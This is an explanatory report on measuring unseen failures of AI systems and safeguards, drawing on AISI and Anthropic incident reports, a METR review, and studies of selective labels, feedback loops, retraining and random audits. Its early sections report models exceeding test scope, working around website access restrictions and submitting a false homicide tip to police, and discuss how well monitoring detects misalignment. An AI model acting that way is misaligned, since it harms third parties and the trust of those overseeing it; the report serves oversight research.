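An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows more clearly why the total number of runs matters. AISI noticed this one first, in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, and published a report on 4 August. It had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine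 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations (21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent).

In Anthropic's July review the figure was six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The two rates differ by a factor of almost 5,000, but one of Anthropic's incidents involved the same model AISI tested, so the gap does not mean that AISI's model was 5,000 times as dangerous. AISI counted repeated runs of a single exercise with the internet switched on. Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have gone online, across many exercises, some of which may have given the model little reason to try. Neither figure measures the rate among ordinary customers, who use the models with safeguards in place and rarely ask for a cyberattack.

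### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a website that the Philadelphia police use to collect information from the public. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

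The site's defences had worked in one sense, since no detective spent time on the tip. But marking a message as spam only records that it looks worthless. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model had left the name and contact fields empty, so even a suspicious member of staff would have had trouble working out whom to complain to. There is almost no chance that the affected party will escalate this kind of failure.

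CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, which was 81 days after the model sent the tip. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports the police's complaint that the company had not informed them for months. Most of the delay seems to have come before Anthropic knew about the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company discovered the tip more than two months after it was sent. If that is right, no more than about 19 of the 81 days passed between discovery and notification. Faster notification would have helped a little, but the larger problem was that nothing drew Anthropic's attention to the tip in July or August.

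The tip was one of several cases. Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts unintended model actions on real websites into four categories. The categories include submitting a sensitive form, as in Philadelphia, and working around restrictions on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, and judged that the cases it had identified "to date" had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

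This doesn't contradict September's search, which had ruled out only further incidents as severe as the four already known, but it shows how easily a reader could take "no other severe cases" to mean "no other cases". Investigators can use the four categories to decide what to look for next, but not to estimate how often a model does any of these things. Anthropic didn't need that estimate to respond. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, which prevents the known kinds of failure there along with any unknown ones that need a live website.

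### From known cases to a judgement of low risk

Companies also have to judge the risk from failures they haven't found. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the period to 15 July, assesses, among other risks, the danger that Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe because they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims or act in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk as low, having previously rated it very low.

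Anthropic considers the expected harm from known misalignment to be low. It considers severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive to be very unlikely, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately used adversarial training processes, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of those models. It relies on these four reasons together and is more confident in some than in others. It rates such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely" on the evidence from the experiments, for example. The report separately addresses misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, and acknowledges that some forms of it may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

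The first reason has the same structure as the argument from silence. Earlier models count in favour of the current ones only if a severe problem in an earlier model would probably have come to light. Suppose the company's methods would find such a problem 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result would then reduce the odds of a hidden problem by 90%. If the methods would find it only 20% of the time, a clean result would reduce the odds by only 20%.

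The break-ins are mixed evidence on how good those methods are. In Anthropic's favour, the incidents did come to light, and it regards them as more severe examples of behaviour it had already described in earlier models. It found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight. But Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe, and that other gaps in its tests probably remain. The oldest incident had been in its records for seven months, and Anthropic began the search that found it because of a competitor's announcement. The incidents fit context-dependent misalignment better than pervasive misalignment, since Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. They are therefore a reason for caution mainly about the part of the argument that deals with context-dependent misalignment.

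In METR's external review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that their best guess was that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the limits of what the models can do, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

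The disagreement is therefore mainly about what supports the rating. If a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, the risk is low even if the company has overlooked many of its failures. A rating based on the company having searched for failures and found few is only as reliable as that search. METR's reason is more reliable for the models it reviewed, but it will weaken as models become more capable, and Anthropic will then need better evidence about the failures it has not seen.

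Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR is investigating the four break-ins separately, with much wider access, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. Its staff can interview Anthropic employees and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so they can look for failures in records other than those that first drew the company's attention.

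## What happens when a system is retrained on the cases it received

When investigators confirm that the classifier missed an escalated conversation, the company usually wants it to catch similar ones in the future. The most direct way is to retrain the classifier on that conversation as well as the flagged cases that reviewers have judged.

Payment companies have for years retrained their fraud classifiers on the cases their investigators check. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) describes the routine at Worldline, a card payment processor. About 200,000 transactions arrive each day, but investigators can contact the holders of only 100 cards, so they choose the cards with the highest classifier scores. Their findings become labels for training the next day's classifier. This is a feedback loop, in which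 a system's past decisions determine the data it learns from next.

### Cases without a verdict

One consequence is that verdicts exist only for cases that an earlier decision caused someone to examine, which researchers call selective labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) studies a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County that receives more than 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide which calls to investigate, and the researchers knew whether a child went into care within the next two years only if a worker had chosen to investigate.

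A model trained on those calls does not learn P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of the outcome Y given the county's information X about the family. It learns

P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1)

where D = 1 means that a call worker decided to investigate. If call workers never investigate a certain kind of call, the model has no examples of it and can only extrapolate from other kinds.

The company in the chatbot example has verdicts on 5,000 flagged conversations and 30 escalated misses, and none on the other 995,000 or so. It could leave those out of the training data. It could also count them all as harmless, which is tempting because nearly all of them are. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study the same habit in medicine, where researchers often record a patient who never had a test as not having the disease. In their notation,

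recorded label = true label × examined

where each term is 1 or 0. An ill patient whom nobody tested gets a 0, just like a healthy one. Doctors test women too rarely for heart disease, for example, so a model trained on such records may recommend testing women less often than men.

Suppose that 1% of conversations are harmful in each of two languages, and that reviewers examine half the conversations in one language and a tenth in the other. The records will show harm in 0.5% of all conversations in the first language and 0.1% in the second. A classifier trained on these records will treat the first language as five times as dangerous.

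Chang and Wiens propose a method that fills in missing labels with provisional probabilities, retrains, and repeats, adjusting for how likely each case was to be examined. The method reduced bias in their simulations, but it can't learn about cases that have no chance of being examined. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating a case as negative if experts would almost certainly have declined to investigate it. This is reasonable when the experts agree because they are right, but it would make matters worse for unseen misses, because those are harmful cases that everyone passed over.

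### Verdicts that come late or never

Other labels arrive late. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured how long a real fraud system took to block compromised cards. It blocked 1% of them within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most of the rest within a week or ten days. A company that trained on yesterday's payments and counted every card without a confirmed fraud as genuine would therefore mislabel about 70% of the compromised cards it would later block.

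Carcillo and colleagues handle the delay by averaging two classifiers. One trains on transactions old enough for their status to be fairly certain, so it is slow to pick up new tactics. The other trains on recent alerts that investigators have checked, so it is up to date but learns only from cases the system selected.

When a bank refuses to open an account because it suspects fraud, it never finds out whether it was right, just as when it blocks a payment. Banks commonly reuse these refusals as confirmed examples of fraud when they train the next model. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of this practice over several rounds of retraining. Its data covered more than 500,000 applications to a large bank over eight months, about 1% of them fraudulent.

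The researchers trained the first model on three months of applications, used a fourth month to set its threshold so that it would flag 5% of honest applicants, and tested it on a fifth. They then moved each period forward by a month and repeated the process with a new model, until they had tested four models. From the second model on, the training examples of fraud were the frauds that earlier models had missed plus every application those models had flagged, honest or not.

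At each step, the bank would have believed it was flagging 5% of honest applicants. The real rate roughly tripled between the first model and the last, and among applicants in the "Old" group it rose from 8% to 30%.

The size of the effect is less surprising given how rare fraud is. Out of 100,000 applications, 1,000 would be fraudulent and 99,000 honest. A model that flags 5% of the honest ones flags 4,950. The next model's examples of fraud would be those 4,950 applications and the 1,000 fraudulent ones, so 83% of them would be honest. That model would learn to flag honest applications like these, and the bank would count those flags as successes because it measures errors against the same labels.

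When the researchers also set a separate threshold for each age group, a common way to equalise false alarms, the gap between the groups still tended to widen as the wrong labels accumulated. Discarding older data brought the believed rate closer to the real one but seemed to increase the disparity between groups.

A chatbot company is better placed than the bank because its reviewers can read a blocked conversation and often reach a verdict, though they can't know what the user would have written next. Fraud departments use control groups to recover some of the missing verdicts, but this lets some fraud through.

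### Thieves who were labelled honest

Wrong labels do the most damage when a company also uses them to check its model. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a food delivery platform in New York with 81 million orders and gives AI agents 210 business tasks to carry out on the platform's records. The simulator tracks which couriers actually steal orders, so the researchers could compare the platform's labels with the truth.

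The simulated platform has an automated risk engine that warns suspicious couriers and deactivates some of them. In one task, the agent had to find the thieves among 308 couriers whom the engine first warned in the second half of the year and never deactivated. One version of the instructions suggested learning from how the engine had treated the couriers it warned in the first half. The truth about those earlier couriers was as follows:

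| Couriers warned in the first half | Thieves | Not thieves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivated | 199 | 4 | 203 |
| Left active | 254 | 202 | 456 |
| Total | 453 | 206 | 659 |

Deactivation was strong evidence of theft, since 98% of the deactivated couriers were thieves. But 56% of the couriers left active were also thieves, so assuming that an active courier was honest would have been wrong more often than right.

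OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much the same. It counted a courier as a thief if the engine had deactivated them or staff had confirmed a theft, and built several statistical models to predict that label. It then tested the models on later couriers it had held back, and reported an AUC of 0.932. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After applying its estimates of costs and some further rules, Astra deactivated one courier and caught none of the 78 thieves it was supposed to find.

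The high score meant that the models could mostly separate couriers the platform had caught from couriers it had not. The platform had caught none of the 308 couriers in the task. The thieves among them probably resembled the earlier thieves whom Astra had labelled honest. Astra's test could not reveal this because it used the same labels.

With shorter instructions that did not mention the engine's history, Astra compared delivery evidence with the destination buildings. It deactivated 65 couriers, including 40 of the 78 targets. The other 25 were also bad accounts, but of a kind the task did not ask about. Across 47 combinations of model and reasoning effort, the mean score rose from 8.8 to 32.0 out of 100 with the shorter instructions.

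The two versions also differed in how much they explained about the thefts, and each combination had only one run per version. Tomitsuka and colleagues therefore conclude only that the wording steered the models, and do not claim that classifiers are worse than rules. The number of thieves the engine missed was also a feature of their simulation. A real platform could miss far fewer, but it would need another source of evidence to know that.

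### The urn model

A feedback loop can turn a small difference into a large one over many rounds. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this with a simple model. One police officer covers two areas, A and B, and visits one of them each day. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B. Each morning someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the officer goes to the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of the same colour. The proportion of red balls is both the system's current estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A.

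If the officer is equally likely to find a crime in either area, the right share of red balls is 50%, but the urn does not tend towards it. If it starts with n red and m black balls, the share of red balls settles at a value drawn from a Beta(n, m) distribution, whose average is the starting share, n ÷ (n + m). With one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With 60 red and 40 black balls, the share will usually settle between about 50% and 70%. A chance imbalance in the starting data therefore persists however long the system runs. An officer who chose an area by tossing a coin each day would learn that crimes were equally likely to be found in both.

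Now suppose that a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. If x is the current share of red balls, the chance that the next new ball is red is

0.10x ÷ (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

At x = 50%, the formula gives 47.6%, which is the correct share for A. But the officer then goes to A less often and finds fewer crimes there. At x = 47.6%, the formula gives 45.2%, so the share keeps falling. It can settle only at 0% or 100%, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it ends at 0%. In the long run, all the officer's visits go to B, although B has only a tenth more crime.

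The urn can take a very long time to approach its extreme outcome. The number of red balls grows roughly as the number of black balls raised to the power 10/11, so for A's share to fall from a half to a tenth, the number of black balls would have to grow about 31 billion times. The result proves that the urn never converges to the right answer, but a real police force with areas this similar would not operate long enough to reach the extreme outcome.

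Patrols concentrate in one area faster when the areas differ more and when older data is discarded sooner. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, removing each ball with a 1% chance after every round because commercial software also gives old crimes less weight. When they paired two busy areas, one should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share moved towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

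### Adding reports and correcting the loop

Police also learn about crime from residents, wherever officers happen to be. Ensign and colleagues call these reported incidents and distinguish them from discovered incidents, which officers find themselves. Only discovered incidents contribute to the feedback loop, because officers find them where the system has sent them.

Suppose that residents' reports match the true rates of 10% and 11%, and that the system gives reports and discoveries half the weight each. Reports add 0.05 red balls a day on average. Discoveries add another 0.05 on the days when the officer visits A, which is a fraction x of all days. Red balls therefore arrive at a rate of 0.05(1 + x), and the same reasoning gives 0.055(2 − x) for black ones. The urn settles when the share of red among new balls equals the share already in it:

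x = 0.05(1 + x) ÷ (0.05(1 + x) + 0.055(2 − x))

This simplifies to x² − 22x + 10 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is 11 − √111, or about 46.4%. The true share is 10/21, or 47.6%, so accurate reports reduce the error from 47.6 percentage points to 1.2. Accurate reports help less when the areas differ more. With true rates of 10% and 20%, area A should receive 33.3% of the visits but ends up with 26.8%.

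To remove the remaining error, the system has to correct for how often the officer visited each area. If the officer goes to A on 90 days out of 100 and to B on the other 10, and finds a crime on a tenth of visits to each, the records will show nine crimes in A and one in B. Dividing each count by the share of days spent there gives 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10 for A and 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 for B, which correctly shows that the areas are equal. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting.

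Ensign and colleagues use a variant that discards records at random. After the officer finds a crime, the variant draws a second ball and adds a new one to the urn only if the two drawn balls have different colours. In the example, the system would keep about a tenth of the crimes discovered in A and nine-tenths of those in B. With this change, the simulated urns moved towards the true shares. A simulation of PredPol, a commercial forecasting product, also came to fluctuate around the right answer, though with noise.

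The correction applies only to discoveries and assumes that residents' reports are accurate. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and warn that their solution might not work without it. If two areas had equal crime but the lowest and highest reporting rates from the Bogotá survey, 13% and 33%, a system that relied only on reports would give the first area 28% of the visits. Giving half the weight to corrected discoveries, which would be more reliable than the reports in this case, would raise that share to 46%, still short of 50%.

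### How far the analogy goes

For a safeguard, the areas correspond to kinds of harm, discovered incidents to flagged cases that reviewers confirm, and reported incidents to manual escalations. If the classifier already recognises explicit threats, reviewers confirm many of them, and the next version has many examples to learn from. A coded form of grooming that the classifier rarely flags produces few examples, so the next version will probably not be much better at recognising it.

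Retraining a classifier can go better than the urn model predicts, for two reasons. The urn doesn't record visits on which the officer finds nothing, but a reviewer who dismisses a false alarm creates a label, and the chatbot example has 4,300 of those in a month. If a classifier starts flagging harmless conversations about chemistry, retraining on the dismissals will teach it to stop. A classifier can also apply what it has learned about one kind of harm to a similar one, whereas a red ball in the urn carries no information about area B.

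In other respects, the urn model understates the problem. Its officer has some chance of visiting either area as long as a ball of that area's colour remains. But a conversation that scores below a classifier's fixed threshold has no chance of being flagged, so inverse weighting would mean dividing by zero. Escalations also resemble the reports in Bogotá much more than the accurate reports in the model.

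Finally, crime in the urn model does not respond to the police, but fraudsters change their methods when the old ones stop working. Pombal and colleagues also simulated this, by adding two artificial features that made fraud easy to spot in one group of applicants during training, then making them useless in the test period, as if the fraudsters had caught on. The 50 models they trained relied so heavily on the two features that they failed to learn other useful patterns. The models that would have done best if nothing had changed were no longer the best.

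### When complaints fall faster than misses

The chatbot company's 300 misses fall into two types. Type A consists of 100 openly threatening conversations, of which people escalated 27. Type B consists of 200 conversations in which a user prepares a scam, of which people escalated only 3. Type B therefore makes up two-thirds of the misses but only a tenth of the escalated misses.

The company retrains its classifier on the 30 escalated misses. Suppose this fixes type A completely and leaves type B unchanged, and that users behave the same way the next month.

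| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Misses of type A | 100 | 0 |
| Misses of type B | 200 | 200 |
| All misses | 300 | 200 |
| Escalated misses | 30 | 3 |
| Unseen misses | 270 | 197 |
| Apparent recall (known cases only) | 96% | 99.6% |
| True recall | 70% | 80% |

Escalated misses have fallen by 90%, while total misses have fallen by a third. Retraining was worthwhile, since the safeguard now catches 100 more harmful conversations a month. But a manager who sees only the escalated misses will think the problem has almost gone, and may reassign the staff working on it.

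Retraining also makes it harder for the company to keep improving the system. Before, people escalated one miss in ten. Now they escalate about one in 67, and three scam conversations a month are very little to learn from. If the company knew that people escalate 27% of type A and 1.5% of type B, it could weight the original examples to recover the correct totals (27 ÷ 0.27 = 100 and 3 ÷ 0.015 = 200). But it can't learn those percentages from the escalations alone. Weighting also wouldn't help with a type C that nobody ever escalated, because there would be no examples to weight.

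Real retraining is rarely so simple. A classifier trained on more threats may become slightly better or worse at detecting scams. Some people who send threats may also learn to phrase them differently, which would reverse part of the company's gain on type A.

### Why companies retrain on escalations anyway

A company that knows its safeguard missed a harmful conversation can hardly wait for a representative sample before acting. Speed is a strong argument for retraining on the cases it has received. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG, a system that updates a guardrail sold by Sangfor Technologies. The guardrail is a small model that screens the messages going into and out of a larger one. Updating it by hand took 40 to 90 hours of work for each new threat. SESG takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work.

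The process starts when Sangfor's security staff confirm a failure. When the guardrail doesn't cover a whole category of harm, the company usually learns of it from a customer, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling getting through. Staff collect at least 30 examples and a description. Language models then write about 4,000 new training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For gambling, the harmless examples also discuss gambling, such as by discouraging it, so that the guardrail can't just learn to block the topic. SESG checks the examples, gives more weight to the kind of mistake the current guardrail tends to make, and retrains it.

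In two months, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threat scenarios without staff having to take over. Someone had already found all 15, so the figure measures how reliably Sangfor repairs a known gap, which is what a customer with a complaint needs. The requirement of 30 examples would also delay retraining on type B in the chatbot example, since collecting them at three escalations a month would take ten months.

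Retraining on complaints also puts the worst cases first when people complain more readily about them. Real examples are valuable too, because invented ones tend to be unlike what users write. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the difference for OpenAI's moderation classifier, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall over all thresholds. A version trained on public and synthetic text scored 0.086 at detecting self-harm in OpenAI's own traffic. Adding 60,000 labelled examples from that traffic raised the score to 0.621. Those examples weren't drawn from complaints, so the result supports using real data in general. Escalations are one source of such data, and for a new threat they may be the only one.

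### Which other cases to add

To counter the bias, a company can have people label conversations that nobody flagged or reported. It can choose these conversations through active learning, in which the current model helps decide which unlabelled cases people should label next. Markov and colleagues selected some cases at random, so that part of the data would resemble ordinary traffic. They selected others because the model gave them a high score, or a score close to 0.5, where it was least certain.

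The team tested this mixture against purely random selection. Both versions started from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the current model scored 500,000 samples of real traffic, people labelled about 2,000 of them, and the team retrained the model. About 40% of the actively chosen samples broke at least one content rule, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For hateful text that calls for violence, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%, so a batch of 2,000 would contain about 13 examples with active selection and fewer than one with random selection. The team tested both versions on the same 5,500 samples of OpenAI's traffic, and the actively trained model did better in every category.

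Active selection, however, still tends to overlook scam conversations that the model is confident are harmless. Their scores are neither high nor close to 0.5, so only the random part of the mixture could include them, and it rarely will. In the chatbot example, 2,000 random conversations would contain 0.6 misses on average.

Carcillo and colleagues found that, in the short term, a system's alerts were less precise when investigators spent five of their 100 daily checks on randomly chosen transactions than when they always checked the riskiest. Precision improved by 5.84% when investigators kept all 100 checks on the riskiest transactions and the researchers added 1,000 random, unexamined ones to the training data, labelled as genuine. Only about 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent, so about two of the 1,000 labels would be wrong, and the random transactions gave the classifier a much better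 picture of normal spending.

This is a fair warning about the drawbacks of random checks, but the experiment could hardly have shown their main benefit. The researchers judged every strategy by the precision of its 100 daily alerts and by other measures based on the same historical labels. Those labels came from Worldline's own detection system and from cardholders' claims, so a random check that uncovered a fraud nobody had noticed would have counted as wasted. Earlier research that the paper summarises also found random selection more useful when behaviour changes in cases far from those the model is uncertain about.

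Work from 2026 has mostly refined the choice of difficult cases. *DriftGuard* (2026) proposes monitoring several signs of change, then retraining a toxicity classifier on uncertain cases and likely misses instead of a random sample of recent posts. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares four active selection strategies with random choice for detecting hate speech on TikTok, with less encouraging results. When one language model supplied the labels, choosing the most uncertain items did no better than random choice for two of the four classifiers and improved the other two by at most 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another strategy did worse than random choice for all four. The large gains at OpenAI came from finding rare content, and active selection helps less when a random sample already contains enough examples.

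SESG looks for harms that nobody has named yet. It converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the average distance to the ten most similar training examples. It clusters the conversations that are further away than 99% of the training examples are from one another, and staff review a cluster once it has 30 members. The method doesn't rely on complaints, so it could find the 200 scam conversations of type B if they were unlike anything in the training data. It would miss them if they resembled ordinary business emails that the guardrail had learned to accept, and it would miss any harm too rare to form a cluster of 30.

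### Testing on cases that escalations did not choose

If a company tested its retrained classifier on the original 30 escalated misses, the classifier would catch 27 of them, or 90%. On a random sample of the original 300 misses, it would catch about 33%. The test cases therefore have to come from a source other than the escalations, and the classifier must not have trained on them.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system in which a newly observed attack or a confirmed error can start an investigation but never changes the rules automatically. The developers divide the examples beforehand into one pool for developing improvements and others for deciding whether to accept them. They also limit how many examples come from any one source, which would stop a few very active reporters from dominating the data.

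To label ordinary traffic for these tests, a stronger model classifies each conversation without access to the guardrail's decision. An independent check then covers the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree. Without that sample, a harmful conversation that both models labeled harmless would count as a correct decision.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) adds a rule for accepting an update. On held-out data, recall may not fall, nor wrongful blocking rise, by more than a set amount. This would protect the company against a repair for threats that made the classifier worse at detecting scams. It would not help with scams the classifier had always missed, since recall would be no lower than before. Updates also begin only when a monitor detects a change in traffic. In ten simulated attack campaigns, the monitor typically raised the alarm once the attack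 made up about 11.5% of traffic, whereas all harmful conversations in the chatbot example make up 0.1%.

The rarity of harmful conversations limits the test set as well. If the company had people read 10,000 of its conversations chosen at random, about ten would be harmful, and about three of those would be misses. With so few, the company could not tell whether retraining had fixed a third of its misses or nearly all of them.

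## Random audits of cases that nobody flagged

A company can look for misses that nobody escalated through a random audit, in which people review unflagged cases drawn by chance. Each case has a known probability of being drawn, called its inclusion probability. If the chatbot company in the invented example randomly draws 10,000 of its 995,000 unflagged conversations, each conversation has an inclusion probability of about 1%.

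Unlike an escalation, the draw does not depend on whether anyone noticed or reported the harm. People escalated nine threats for every scam, although scams made up two-thirds of the company's 300 misses. A random audit of 10,000 conversations would find about three misses, on average one threat and two scams. To estimate the total, the company divides by the inclusion probability:

estimated misses = misses found ÷ inclusion probability = 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300

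The estimated 300 misses and the 700 harmful conversations that the safeguard flagged give a recall of 70%, which matches the true figure. But the audit could easily have found one miss or five, and the company would then have estimated about 100 misses or about 500. If there were only 60 misses in total, an audit of this size would find three or more about 2.5% of the time. If there were 870, it would find three or fewer about 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval for the total is therefore roughly 60 to 870, so recall could be anywhere from about 45% to 92%, a range that narrows only slowly as the audit gets larger.

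| Conversations read | Misses found (typical) | 95% interval for all misses | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 60–870 | 45–92% |
| 50,000 | 15 | 170–490 | 59–81% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 200–430 | 62–78% |

At two minutes per conversation, reviewing the last row's conversations would take one person about two years of full-time work. A company can learn more from the same amount of review by sampling conversations with higher risk scores more often and weighting the results to compensate.

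Even the smallest of these audits gives a better estimate of recall than the company's own records, which put it at 96%, but it does very little to stop harm. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) proves that the share of fraud caught by random inspection grows only in proportion to the share of transactions inspected. Similarly, an audit of 1% of the unflagged conversations finds about 1% of the misses.

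Reviewers' mistakes matter more here than in the review of flagged cases, because nearly everything in the sample is harmless. If reviewers wrongly judged one harmless conversation in 1,000 to be harmful, they would report ten false misses along with the three real ones. The company would then estimate about 1,300 misses and a recall of 35%. A second reviewer can correct most of this error by rereading only those 13 conversations. Harmful conversations that the first reviewer judged harmless are harder to find, because they could be anywhere among the other 9,987.

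### When an audit finds nothing

Suppose the 10,000 conversations had contained no misses at all. If a fraction p of the unflagged conversations are misses, the chance of drawing none in a sample of n is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

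p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. The same arithmetic lies behind the earlier limit of 3 ÷ b.

For 10,000 conversations without a miss, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.03%, or about 300 of the 995,000. The company really does have 300 misses, and one audit in twenty would find none of them. To show that there were no more than ten misses, which would put recall at about 99%, the company would need a sample of roughly 300,000 without a miss.

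### An audit of a mental-health chatbot

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Ash has two safeguards for users at risk of suicide or self-injury. The chatbot itself is supposed to recognise the risk and offer crisis resources, such as a helpline number. A separate classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with similar help if it detects a risk.

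The researchers drew 20,000 conversations at random, half from September 2025 and half from December. Clinicians could not read them all, so a second language model screened each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Clinicians then read the conversations that this model had marked but the classifier had missed.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
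| Marked by the second model | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as involving risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

In September, a conversation went to the clinicians if any of four runs marked it. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so in December the researchers required marks from at least three of the four runs. The two months' results are therefore not directly comparable.

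The clinicians confirmed 80 conversations in which the classifier had missed a risk. In 77 of them, the chatbot had given crisis resources anyway. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, which the chatbot understood but the classifier did not pick up. The chatbot failed to give crisis resources in the other three conversations, which all concerned self-injury. In one, the user had written only an ambiguous "SH" near the end. In another, the chatbot calmed the user down without mentioning a helpline, and the user later thanked it.

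Stamatis and colleagues report the three failures as 0.38% of the 800 conversations that the second model marked. But the classifier had already caught 456 of those 800, and the clinicians found no risk in another 264. The classifier had missed a confirmed risk in the remaining 80, and the chatbot failed in three of those, or about 4%.

The second model had first flagged all of these cases, but it might have missed others. To check, clinicians read a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 conversations without knowing how either the classifier or the second model had labeled them. They found six that involved risk. The second model had flagged all six, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in each.

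With no failures in 600 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.5% on the failure rate across all conversations. But only about 1% of the conversations involved any risk, so even a chatbot that failed every user at risk would have a failure rate of only about 1%. The chatbot succeeded with all six users at risk, which gives a 95% interval of 54.1% to 100% for its success rate with such users. It could therefore fail about 46% of them and still have a 2.5% chance of succeeding with all six. The 80 cases suggest that it does much better than that, but only for risks that the second model can detect.

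The random sample also gives a rough estimate of how well the classifier worked on its own. Finding six conversations involving risk among 600 suggests there were about 200 in the full 20,000, so the classifier's 80 confirmed misses would be about 40% of them. The true total could be anywhere from about 75 to 430, and at the upper end the confirmed misses would be just under a fifth. Ash's users were fairly well protected mainly because the chatbot did not depend on the classifier.

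Four of the six authors, including Stamatis, work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash, and the company helped fund a fifth author's research. The blinded review of the 600 conversations offers some protection against bias. Everyone in the sample had agreed to share their data for research, and people who decline might talk about suicide differently. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a sample of 600 can't detect rare kinds of failure.

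### Few errors in a very large archive

A low error rate can also be misleading when harmful cases are rare. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) studied 124,757 discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers collaborate on software, to find those that were toxic, meaning rude or hostile enough to make a reasonable contributor feel unwelcome.

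A small language model labelled every discussion as toxic or non-toxic and scored it for features such as escalating tension and subtle criticism. A second program used those scores to pick the labels most likely to be wrong, and two researchers checked the 1,874 discussions it chose, which took about 16 hours of work. They changed 155 labels from non-toxic to toxic and 14 from toxic to non-toxic, which left 946 discussions labelled toxic.

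The researchers then audited the discussions that the second program had not picked out. Among 4,800 of these that the model had labelled non-toxic, they found four toxic ones (0.083%; 95% interval 0.023% to 0.213%). They concluded that the method misses very few toxic discussions and estimated its overall accuracy at 99.90%.

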